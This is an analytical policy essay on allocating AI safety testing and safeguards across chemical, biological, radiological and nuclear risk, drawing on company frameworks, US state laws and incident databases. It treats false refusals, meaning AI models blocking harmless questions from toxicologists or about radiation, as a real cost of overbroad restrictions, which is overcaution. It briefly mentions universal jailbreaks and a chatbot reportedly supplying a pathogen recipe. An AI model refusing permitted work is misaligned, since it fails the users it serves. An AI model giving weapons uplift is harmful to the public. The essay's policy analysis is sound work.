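# Allocating AI safety and policy effort across nuclear, biological and chemical risk

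## What CBRN covers and who divides the effort

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, four types of weapons that governments have long planned against as a group. Since 2023, AI companies and regulators have also used this grouping for the risk that an AI model could help someone build or use a weapon that kills large numbers of people. Companies test their models for this risk and add safeguards, government bodies run their own tests, and foundations fund research. All of them have limited people, time and money, so they have to decide how much goes to each domain.

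### The four domains

A chemical weapon harms through toxicity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines them broadly, including every toxic chemical and precursor unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The definition also covers munitions and devices designed to release such chemicals. Much therefore depends on intent, and the same drum of an industrial chemical can be lawful or a chemical weapon depending on why someone has it. This makes things difficult for AI companies, because a question about that chemical can look the same whether an engineer or an attacker types it.

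Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants, according to *Biological weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Some of the organisms are contagious, so an outbreak can travel far from the attack and across borders. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons do not reproduce. A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans biological weapons.

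Toxins are both chemical and biological. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, but it acts as a chemical, so it can kill the person exposed to it without spreading to others. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban toxin weapons, and the OPCW counts them as both chemical and biological weapons. Laboratories can also synthesise many toxins without the organism. A company with separate budgets for chemistry and biology has to decide which one covers toxins, and its testers can easily cover them twice or miss them.

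The last two domains, radiological and nuclear, both involve radioactive material, and people often confuse them. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction of splitting atoms, which causes an explosion far larger than that of any conventional bomb. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction, for instance with ordinary explosives (a "dirty bomb"), and its distinctive harm comes from radiation and contamination. A German definition in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, similarly uses "nuclear" for nuclear fuels and the effects of chain reactions, and "radiological" for all other radioactive substances. A radiological weapon also poisons people in a sense, but course material from the EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation institutes, distinguishes it from a chemical weapon because the poisoning comes from radiation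 and involves no chemical reaction.

Some planners add explosives to the list and use the acronym CBRNE, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

### Where the grouping came from

The grouping began in military and civil defence planning. According to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, the US military spoke of NBC (nuclear, biological and chemical) weapons, while emergency responders commonly said "weapons of mass destruction". After the Cold War, the Pentagon worried mainly about enemy states using chemical or biological weapons against American troops. Around 1998, American planners discussing what terrorists might use added radiological weapons to the list and adopted the term "CBRN".

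The term CBRN now applies to both military defence and civil preparedness, and NATO (2025) set out requirements for both in a single document. Kelley and Curling, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, compared the terms in NATO's medical and operational CBRN publications to see whether they were consistent. The grouping is practical for people who respond to attacks, because a unit in protective suits has to detect, avoid and clean up the hazard whichever of the four it is. It is much less informative about how hard each weapon is to make, which is what an AI model might change.

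CBRN entered AI policy unevenly in the second half of 2023. In July, several AI companies made voluntary commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to give significant attention in their testing to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", a list that left out nuclear weapons.

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of model ability to safeguards. Anthropic (2023) gave CBRN as an example of misuse and defined the term in a footnote, adding that some of the domains would become more or less relevant to testing over time. The company started with bioweapons and expected to work with experts on the wider group of CBRN risks "in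 the near future".

President Biden's order followed on October 30. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), one mark of a potentially dangerous model was that it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. All four domains were in that definition. The detailed instructions leaned heavily towards one of them:

- The section on CBRN threats had "a particular focus on biological weapons".
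- Until federal testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons. The order had no matching line for the other three domains.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data came under the reporting rules at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models (10^23 operations against 10^26).

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed CBRN as one of four categories of risk that the company would track, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI said it grouped risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list compact. It wrote that a model that let people with basic training create CBRN threats would call for drastic action, especially in biology and chemistry, because those weapons have lighter material requirements.

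The people who wrote "CBRN" into AI policy were already giving its parts unequal weight, mostly favouring biology, and gave little argument for the proportions.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models but does not require licenses for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved nuclear and radiological risk into a research category, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for Californian and EU rules, still treats CBRN as one category. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists CBRN as a single risk, according to Chin.

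### Who divides the effort, and what they spend

Three kinds of organisation make these decisions, and they pay in different currencies.

Developers first allocate testing time. To test a domain properly, a company needs outside specialists, questions they have written, and often a special version of the model. To see the worst case, OpenAI planned to test copies it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. Little of this carries over to other domains, since virologists' questions don't help judge what a model knows about reactors.

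Developers also spend money on safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for dangerous requests. Classifiers cost money to run and cause false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request, such as a toxicologist's question about how a pesticide affects farm workers. False refusals are a bigger problem in biology than in nuclear weapons, because far more people have honest questions about biology than about warheads. In extreme cases, a company may also have to delay a release. Anthropic committed in 2023 to delay a model, or pause the training of larger ones, if its safety measures fell behind.

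Safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI) and ministries allocate expert staff and access to classified information. Staff are hard to reassign between fields, because a weapons physicist with a security clearance cannot do a microbiologist's work. Access matters most where the key knowledge is classified, because a company may be unable to tell whether its model has produced something dangerous if nobody there is allowed to know the right answer. A government can check, but each check takes up the time of the few people with clearances. In the 2023 order, Biden directed the Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear expertise, to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards. Marotta's legal note *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the 2026 order's "covered frontier model" designation as the first classified one.

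Funders, meaning foundations and public grant programmes, have the widest choice because their grants need not go to work on AI models at all. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a brief for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommended tests of AI models, customer checks at companies that sell synthetic DNA, early warning of outbreaks and stockpiles of protective equipment. A foundation could fund research on any of these. A developer has much less reason to, so a division of effort that suits a foundation may be wrong for a developer.

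### The terms of the argument

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do towards a weapon with AI than without it. In baking, for example, if a beginner with a cookbook makes a decent loaf four times in ten, and with an AI model's help seven times in ten, the uplift is three loaves in ten. The cookbook is the *baseline*, the tools a person is assumed to have without the AI. Without the cookbook, the uplift would look larger, though the model is the same. For weapons, Anthropic set its 2023 baseline at sources such as search engines and textbooks. It left out other companies' language models to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company excuses its own model by citing the others.

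A beginner without an oven can't bake bread, however good the advice. The lack of an oven is the *binding constraint*, the obstacle that actually stops the person. For an attacker, it might be missing material or missing skill. Better answers from an AI model raise the danger only if they loosen that constraint or help the attacker find a way around it.

A *threat model* describes who attacks, with what kind of weapon, and how AI contributes. For example, a homeowner who expects a passing thief to climb through the kitchen window on a summer night knows which window to shut, whereas "burglary" is too vague to act on. Chin points out that the term implies an attacker, which some AI risks lack, but it fits CBRN risk, which Chin classes as deliberate misuse by people.

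The *severity floor* is the smallest harm that a framework, study or law counts. Floors in this field vary widely. Anthropic's in 2023 was on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI used the same dollar figure, or severe harm to "many individuals", without saying how many. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. An attack that killed five thousand people would meet Anthropic's floor but fall far short of Chin's figure. Analysts who use different floors can therefore divide the effort differently even if they agree on every fact about the weapons.

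The remaining terms describe the effort itself. *Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem already receives relative to its size. A small cove with no lifeguards, for example, is more neglected than a busy beach with two. *Tractability* is how much a unit of added effort reduces the risk. Adding a lifeguard does a lot of good if swimmers get into trouble in front of the chair, but almost none if they drown at night after the guard has gone home. *Marginal return* is the harm prevented by the next unit of effort, rather than the average one.

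### Where the next unit goes

A numerical example shows how the marginal and the average differ. Suppose twenty people a year would drown at the busy beach without guards. The first guard prevents ten of those deaths, the second prevents four, and a third would prevent one. At the cove, three people a year drown, and a first guard would save two of them. The busy beach is still more dangerous, with six deaths a year to the cove's three, and its two guards have the better record, saving an average of seven lives each. But the town should send its next guard to the cove, where that guard would save two people a year instead of one.

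The question for CBRN has the same form: where would the next unit of effort prevent most harm?

The most dangerous domain is not necessarily where additional effort would do the most good. Earlier work may have already made the easiest gains there. Controls on materials may hold attackers back whatever they can learn from an AI model. AI may also add little to what the likely attackers already know, in which case AI safety money would be better spent on another domain, though customs inspections might still be very useful in this one. These are not reasons to spread effort evenly. If the most dangerous domain is also neglected and is where AI helps attackers most, nearly all additional effort should go there.

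Deciding how to divide effort requires four inputs for each domain: severity (how much harm an attack could do), uplift, existing controls (the treaties, guarded materials and inspections already in an attacker's way) and neglectedness. Tractability has no single value for a domain because it depends on who is allocating the effort. An AI developer can change what its own model will explain but has no power to inspect a reactor, while the reverse may be true of a ministry with inspectors.

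## Whether to treat the four domains as one category

A company or government has to decide whether CBRN is one problem or several before it measures anything, because that decision determines what it will measure. If a company's safety framework has a single CBRN threshold, the company needs only one verdict on each new model and can reach it with whichever test it already has. If the framework has a separate threshold for each of the four domains, the company needs a test, a set of specialists and a published result for each.

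An organisation can treat the four domains as one category for some purposes and separately for others. For example, it can use one term in its policy, test each domain separately, and protect all four with the same safeguards. Most of the harm from using a single category occurs in testing, while the good arguments for keeping it mostly concern safeguards, reporting and law.

### What a single category does to testing

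The most direct drawback of treating the domains as one category is that developers end up using biology tests to assess chemical risk. Using a test in one domain to assess risk in another is called a *proxy evaluation*. Proxies are tempting because good tests are slow and expensive to build. OpenAI, for example, has used biology tests for chemistry.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this can happen. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer and noted that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. The template's CBRN threshold covers help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people, but the measurement attached to it uses only biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The developer presumes that a model has crossed the threshold if it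 performs about as well as certain earlier models on those benchmarks. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology would not trigger that presumption.

A proxy works if abilities in biology and chemistry rise together, and some probably do. Looking up a published hazard is much the same task in either field. Practical work overlaps less, since growing an organism and making a chemical take different skills and equipment. A company that uses a proxy to avoid the expense of a proper chemistry test still has to run one at least once to know how good the proxy is.

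A combined score can also hide opposite results. Suppose a company asks a model 100 questions in biology and 100 in chemistry, and treats a combined score above 60% as dangerous. The model gets 30 right in biology and 80 in chemistry, which makes 55%, so the company releases it. The next model gets 70 in biology and 40 in chemistry, which is also 55%, but now biology is the domain above 60%. The company could instead treat a model as dangerous if either score passes 60%. That is safer, but if it publishes only the verdict, outsiders still can't tell which domain was responsible. Separate scores are feasible, and an Amazon study has covered all four domains.

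Expertise then becomes concentrated in one field, because hiring tends to follow testing. A company that starts with virologists gets good questions about viruses and learns something useful from the answers, which gives it a reason to hire another virologist. Nobody on the team notices what the chemistry questions are missing. Biologists can organise many of their tests around named pathogens. If they approach chemistry the same way, they will list, say, 500 dangerous chemicals and ask the model about each one. That measures whether the model recognises hazards that ordinary safety sheets already describe. A chemical's danger depends heavily on the quantity, the setting and how someone intends to use it, so a useful test would measure how much practical work the model can help with.

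Restricting all of CBRN after a worrying result in biology also blocks harmless questions in the other domains, where nobody has measured the risk. Suppose users ask a million harmless questions a day about radiation, mostly for medicine, power stations and homework, and a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand. Extending the restrictions to radiation would then block a thousand harmless questions a day. Without a radiological test, the company wouldn't know how much risk this prevented, if any.

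Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, accept that better methods would reduce a specific risk while keeping useful abilities, for example by reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They also accept that such precise methods take more technical effort than less targeted ones.

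The last drawback is that outsiders can't check a broad claim. A company that calls its model "CBRN safe" is making four claims at once, perhaps with evidence for only one of them. That evidence may well be sound, but outsiders have no way to know whether the company tested the other three domains.

### The lone attacker with a virus

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, think attention to AI and weapons of mass destruction has narrowed too far since 2023, to a single threat model they call the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They agree that this danger is real, and open with an example from that year, when Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a government building beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled,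 and Casagrande said an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe.

Part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint is that states and terrorist groups get too little study. A group with trained scientists needs less instruction than a lone amateur, but it may want help evading export controls and concealing its activities, and they warn that advanced AI can help with both. A case from September 2026 supports their concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Testing how much a model helps beginners would reveal little about users like these.

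Hersman and Nelson also reject using a pandemic virus as a proxy for all other threats. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, because these all involve different technical steps. They note that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no details on whether the same model could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

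They also worry about missed warnings. Someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and a safety system that reacts only to the worst weapons would miss that warning. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain more broadly that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons.

The TIME essay is short and has no figures for how companies divide their testing, so it is better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are. Hersman and Nelson also call the neglected threats "more probable", but expected harm also depends on how many people each threat could kill. Suppose a chemical attack that kills 500 people is a hundred times as likely as a pandemic that kills five million. The expected death toll from the pandemic would still be a hundred times higher. On those numbers, a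 funder should spend more on biology, but a biology test would still be a poor way to find out what a model can do in chemistry.

A common-sense objection to separate chemistry tests has much the same answer. In the worst case, a pathogen could spread around the world with an extremely high death rate, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone makes and releases. If chemicals can't do comparable harm, chemistry looks like a lower priority.

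Supporters of separate tests can accept all of that, because their argument doesn't depend on the two worst cases being equally bad. They argue that chemistry has its own dangers, which a team looking for contagion will overlook. The clearest is scale, because many compounds that nobody would call a chemical weapon are manageable in a laboratory or even a factory, but the consequences could be very different if someone made or released far more. Help with large quantities would therefore matter much more in a chemistry test than in a test about contagious disease.

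The two fields can still share software for running tests, grading methods and techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Both also need tests that use images and instrument readings, since text alone misses part of what a scientist does. But they need different questions and different people to write them.

One chemistry test of this kind now exists. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark of chemistry questions whose answers could support either research or harm. US government specialists, including some from its AI standards centre CAISSI, advised on the scope and the types of question. Scale signed the research agreement in February 2025 and announced the benchmark, the first to come out of it, in October 2026. Building the test may have taken only part of those twenty months, but a company that decides to split its testing probably won't have the new tests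 right away.

### What the category does well

Many safeguards work the same way regardless of the weapon. METR's template lists identity checks on customers, monitoring and banning of accounts, training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief who steals the weights gets the model's capabilities in all four domains, so separate biological and nuclear plans for preventing theft would make no sense. Fixing a universal jailbreak, a trick that bypasses the safeguards generally and gets a model to answer questions it should refuse, also helps in every domain. The template calls for thousands of hours of testing to check that nobody can find one.

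Chin's work on catastrophic AI risks shows both the uses and the limits of treating CBRN as one category. Chin gives CBRN a single profile, deliberate misuse, which calls for measures such as identity checks and better security whatever the weapon. But to trace an attack step by step, Chin modelled only biological weapons. The shared profile also lists the reach of CBRN harm as "internalized", meaning largely confined to those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with an outbreak that crosses borders.

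Attackers can also switch weapons. If a company blocks help with biological weapons but not chemical ones, someone who wants to kill people by any means may turn to chemistry, which would undo some of the benefit of the biology safeguards. A team that watches all four domains can see one user moving between them, whereas four separate teams might each see only a few questions that look harmless. Hersman and Nelson's point about rehearsal, which they use to argue for wider coverage, is therefore also a good reason to keep the monitoring in one place. Switching is a concern mainly when the same attacker could obtain either weapon, so blocking help with biology doesn't create a nuclear threat from someone who has no access to nuclear material.

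A single reporting channel saves time for a similar reason. An employee who sees a worrying conversation about a toxin should not have to work out whether it belongs to the chemical or biological desk before telling anyone.

Treating the four domains as one category also makes it harder to drop one too early. METR's template excludes radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the material is so hard to get that AI models "could not overcome" the obstacle. Both judgments may be right. But the nuclear one depends partly on what AI can do, which changes quickly, and help with evading export controls could make the material easier to get. The radiological one depends on counting deaths, but a dirty bomb that killed few people could still contaminate a city centre at enormous cost. A company that has to assess CBRN for every new model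 has a regular occasion to revisit these judgments, but it may never reconsider a domain it has removed from its list.

This protection is weak if a company can test only biology and still claim to have covered "CBRN". It becomes meaningful when the company runs at least a brief check in every domain and records why it went no further. METR's template does state its reasons, so an outsider can dispute them.

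Legislators have a more practical motive for grouping the domains. A law that treated each domain separately would have to settle where toxins belong, set a casualty figure for each weapon and keep those figures up to date. A single clause avoids this, and other legislatures can easily copy it.

### What the law does with CBRN

The EU's code, published in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) followed that September. New York amended its own law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats SB 53's CBRN clause word for word. Illinois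 passed a law in 2026 with a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers under CBRN | Smallest harm it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Enabling "attacks or accidents", including by making weapons or materials significantly easier to design, acquire, release or use, or significantly more harmful | No figure in the CBRN definition |
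| California SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of any of the four weapons | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |

Both American figures fell during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly, set the floor at more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gave New York's original floor as 100 or more.

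The size of the floor determines which domains the category contains in practice. Many plausible chemical attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but far fewer would kill thousands, the floor that Anthropic used in 2023. California's $1 billion alternative brings in radiological attacks that contaminate property but kill few people. A developer that sets its thresholds by thousands of deaths could therefore leave out attacks that California counts.

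The EU's wording is broader in other ways. It includes accidents, and it explicitly covers acquisition and materials, so helping someone smuggle radioactive material clearly falls under it. California's wording would cover the same help only if it counted as assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, which a court might have to decide.

California and New York also built a baseline into their definitions by excluding information that the public could find in much the same form without using a foundation model, the kind of general AI model that chatbots run on. As under Anthropic's 2023 baseline, the exclusion doesn't cover information that is available only from a competitor's model. Its effect probably differs by domain, because plenty of chemical hazard data is in public databases, while some of the most sensitive nuclear knowledge is classified.

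SB 53 doesn't require a test in each domain. Large developers must publish how they define their thresholds, and must summarise their risk assessments and the results for each new frontier model. They may use several tiers of threshold but don't have to break anything down by weapon. A company could probably comply by publishing a CBRN section that contains only biology results. If it then called the model "CBRN safe", it might violate the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The legislators' findings list "biological attacks" as a concern and don't mention the other three domains.

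Outside audits might not fill the gap. Illinois requires leading developers to have annual third-party audits, but the auditors check whether a company followed its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If those standards set one CBRN threshold and require only a biology test, a company can pass the audit without testing for chemical, radiological or nuclear risk.

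A single category works well for incident reporting because nobody has to classify the weapon first. California has one channel for all critical safety incidents, with a deadline of 15 days, and New York's deadline is 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The rules may still change. As California puts SB 53 into practice, one of its choices is how detailed companies' frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify*, a group report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026). State officials could use that choice to encourage companies to report results by domain. Congress could also make the state definitions irrelevant. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

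### What STREAM asks developers to publish

Developers can report by domain without waiting for a law. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for the documents that companies publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and some apply only to certain tests, such as those that people grade by hand. A developer that follows the standard should publish:

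- the threat model and the capability that the test is relevant to, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the danger, and a sample question with the model's response
- the number and type of questions, the scoring method, how the developer created and checked the grading criteria, and who or what did the grading
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out its full ability
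- typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions
- how people performed on the test and who they were, or a reason for having no human comparison and some other point of reference
- the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would prove it wrong, predictions about near-term performance, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

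Suppose a company calls its model safe for chemistry because it scored only 40% on a test. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know whether the questions were about chemistry, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how trained chemists scored. A model that refuses to answer scores badly however much it knows, and a score of 40% would be alarming if trained chemists averaged 35% on the same questions.

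McCaslin and colleagues also give the real example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which included a version of the published benchmark ProtocolQA that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI did this to make the test harder and more realistic. Such changes can make a test more useful, but outsiders can't interpret the scores properly unless the company documents the changes.

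When details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer omit them from the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same arrangement could suit nuclear tests, where the right answers may be classified.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not the quality of the test, so a company can describe a weak test perfectly. The criteria also don't include whether the developer ran a test in every domain its conclusion covers. A company could score full marks for a biology benchmark while publishing nothing on chemistry. One extra line per domain, giving either the name of a test or the words "not tested", would fix this.

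### When to split

Two threats need separate treatment if they differ in their attackers, binding constraints, experts or safeguards. One difference is enough, but it justifies splitting only the part of the work it affects.

| What differs | What to split | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The threat model | An amateur needs teaching, while a trained group may want help to avoid detection |
| Binding constraint | The test and the capability threshold | Quantity limits a chemical attack, while a contagious pathogen multiplies after release |
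| Experts | The testing team and its budget | A virologist can't grade answers about large-scale chemical production |
| Safeguard | The restriction | Screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing about radioactive material |

By this test, chemical and biological weapons need separate evaluations, thresholds and specialists, but can share identity checks, account monitoring and a reporting channel. Radiological and nuclear weapons also need thresholds separate from each other, because someone with radioactive material from a hospital still lacks material that could sustain a nuclear explosion. Some of the same physicists could probably work on both.

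The test can also split a single domain. A contagious virus and a non-contagious biological agent have different constraints, so a company that has tested only for pandemics should not claim to have covered biology. Toxins could reasonably go to either the chemists or the biologists, as long as the company records which team is responsible for them.

A small developer may be able to afford only one thorough test. If that test covers help with pandemic viruses, the developer should say so and make no claim about CBRN risk as a whole. Larger companies can test each domain separately without spending the same amount on each. For example, ten people might work on biology all year while one physicist with a security clearance spends two days checking a new model's nuclear knowledge. Whether two days is enough depends on how much harm a nuclear attack could do and how well existing controls already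 prevent one.

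## Comparing possible harm and existing controls

To divide effort sensibly, an organisation needs a range of outcomes for each domain, a rough probability for each outcome, and an account of the obstacles an attacker already faces. People often compare weapons only by their worst cases, such as a destroyed city or a pandemic that kills millions. Those comparisons leave out probability, and they depend on how extreme a scenario the person describing it imagines.

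### Severity as a range

Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks with some weapon, 900 kill nobody, 90 kill ten people each, nine kill 100 each and one kills 10,000. The typical attack kills nobody, but the average is about 12 deaths per attack, and the worst attack causes 85% of all the deaths. A planner who looked only at typical attacks would ignore this weapon, and one who looked only at the worst attack would expect 10,000 deaths every time.

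In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that a lone attacker or very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti put the baseline chance at 0.15% a year and the deaths from such an epidemic at 2.5 million. Righetti was 90% confident that the chance was between 0.02% and 1.4%, and 90% confident that the deaths would be between 100,000 and 10 million. A computer simulation combining these ranges gave about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. This is a long-run average, and most years would have no deaths from such an attack.

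Multiplying the two central figures gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the estimate of 2,000. This is probably because the ranges are lopsided, and multiplying the middles of lopsided ranges doesn't always give the middle of the combined range. The difference matters much less than the width of the interval, whose top is 240 times its bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and also arrived at a central figure of 2,000, with an even wider interval of 100 to 68,000. A funder who saw only "2,000 deaths a year" would not know how uncertain the estimate is.

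Forecasts at several levels of harm can also give a range. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that if forecasters assign a 5% chance to a pandemic and also a 5% chance to human extinction from one, they must believe that every pandemic would end in extinction.

The same reasoning works on real forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports their forecasts for genetically engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, 0.8% that one would kill at least 10%, and 0.01% that one would cause extinction. These figures imply that one in five of the disasters that kill more than 1% of humanity would kill at least 10%,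 and one in 400 would cause extinction.

The biorisk experts' figures were 10.25%, 3% and 1%, so they expected about one in ten such disasters to cause extinction. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of less than three for the chance of a huge outbreak, but by a factor of about forty for the chance that it would then end humanity. These ratios are rough because the figures come from separate surveys, and only seven biorisk experts answered the later one.

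### The historical record

A few well-documented events give a sense of scale, though only two of them were terrorist or criminal attacks.

| Event | Deaths | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 (chemical) | 13 at the time or soon after, and another victim in 2020 | More than 5,000 people sought treatment |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 (biological) | 5 | 17 other people fell ill, and cleaning the buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
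| Goiânia accident, Brazil, 1987 (radiological) | 4 | Contamination of about 250 people, and checks on more than 100,000 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 (nuclear) | Roughly 70,000 to 140,000 by the end of the year | Destruction of most of the city |
| Covid-19, 2020 and 2021 (pandemic yardstick) | About 15 million more than in normal years, by the World Health Organization's estimate | Economic disruption worldwide |

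The best-known chemical and biological attacks, the Tokyo subway sarin attack and the US anthrax letters, together killed fewer than 20 people. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, had money and trained chemists. It also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts caused no known deaths. The FBI concluded that the anthrax sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the skill and the material.

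Both domains could produce greater harm than these attacks did. Iraqi government forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988, and an accidental gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so we can learn little from the letters about a contagious weapon. A natural pandemic is a better guide to how far a contagious disease can spread, though an attacker might well fail to start one.

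Scavengers in Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Few people died, but the authorities had to demolish houses and remove large amounts of contaminated waste.

The best source on ordinary incidents is the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Its successor has 593 events up to 2024, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025). The events include plots that never became attacks.

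Chemical weapons featured in 76.9% of the events, biological weapons in 22.3%, radiological material in 9.6%, and attempts to get nuclear material in 3%. The shares total more than 100% because some plotters considered several weapons. Only 284 of the events were attacks or attempted attacks, of which 83.5% were chemical and 9.9% biological. In the database, every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, and the last radiological attack was in 2009.

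Most of these attacks did little harm. Binder counted 546 deaths in 35 years, an average of fewer than two per attack, and at least 5,845 injuries. The true totals are probably higher, because public information was missing for some attacks. It is unclear what share of attacks killed anyone, because Binder counts 65 that did, which would be 23%, but also gives the share as 31.3%. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year after 2017 had more than ten.

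At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder argues that researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists, and that insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Insurgents often have more money than terrorists and safer places to work, so they may deserve more attention in chemical threat models than lone amateurs.

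The database understates chemical harm because it leaves out attacks by states and crimes with no ideological motive. A separate, experimental database of criminal cases has only 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries.

### How the severity floor changes the ranking

If the threshold is about 100 casualties, including the injured, chemical weapons rank first. The Tokyo subway sarin attack far exceeds it, while the anthrax letters, with 22 victims, fall short. Chemical attacks are also far more common than the other types. A radiological incident like Goiânia would count only if casualties include people who were contaminated but not ill.

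If the threshold is thousands of deaths, no attack in Binder's database qualifies, since all of them together killed fewer than 1,000 people. States have exceeded this threshold with chemical weapons, and a single nuclear weapon or a contagious pathogen could easily exceed it. Radiological weapons mostly drop out of the ranking.

At millions of deaths, only nuclear weapons and contagious pathogens remain. The tournament's forecasts show how these two change places as the floor rises.

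| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon kills at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 expected attacks | 3.4 expected attacks |
| Biological weapon kills at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 expected attacks | 0 expected attacks |
| Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people, by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
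| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

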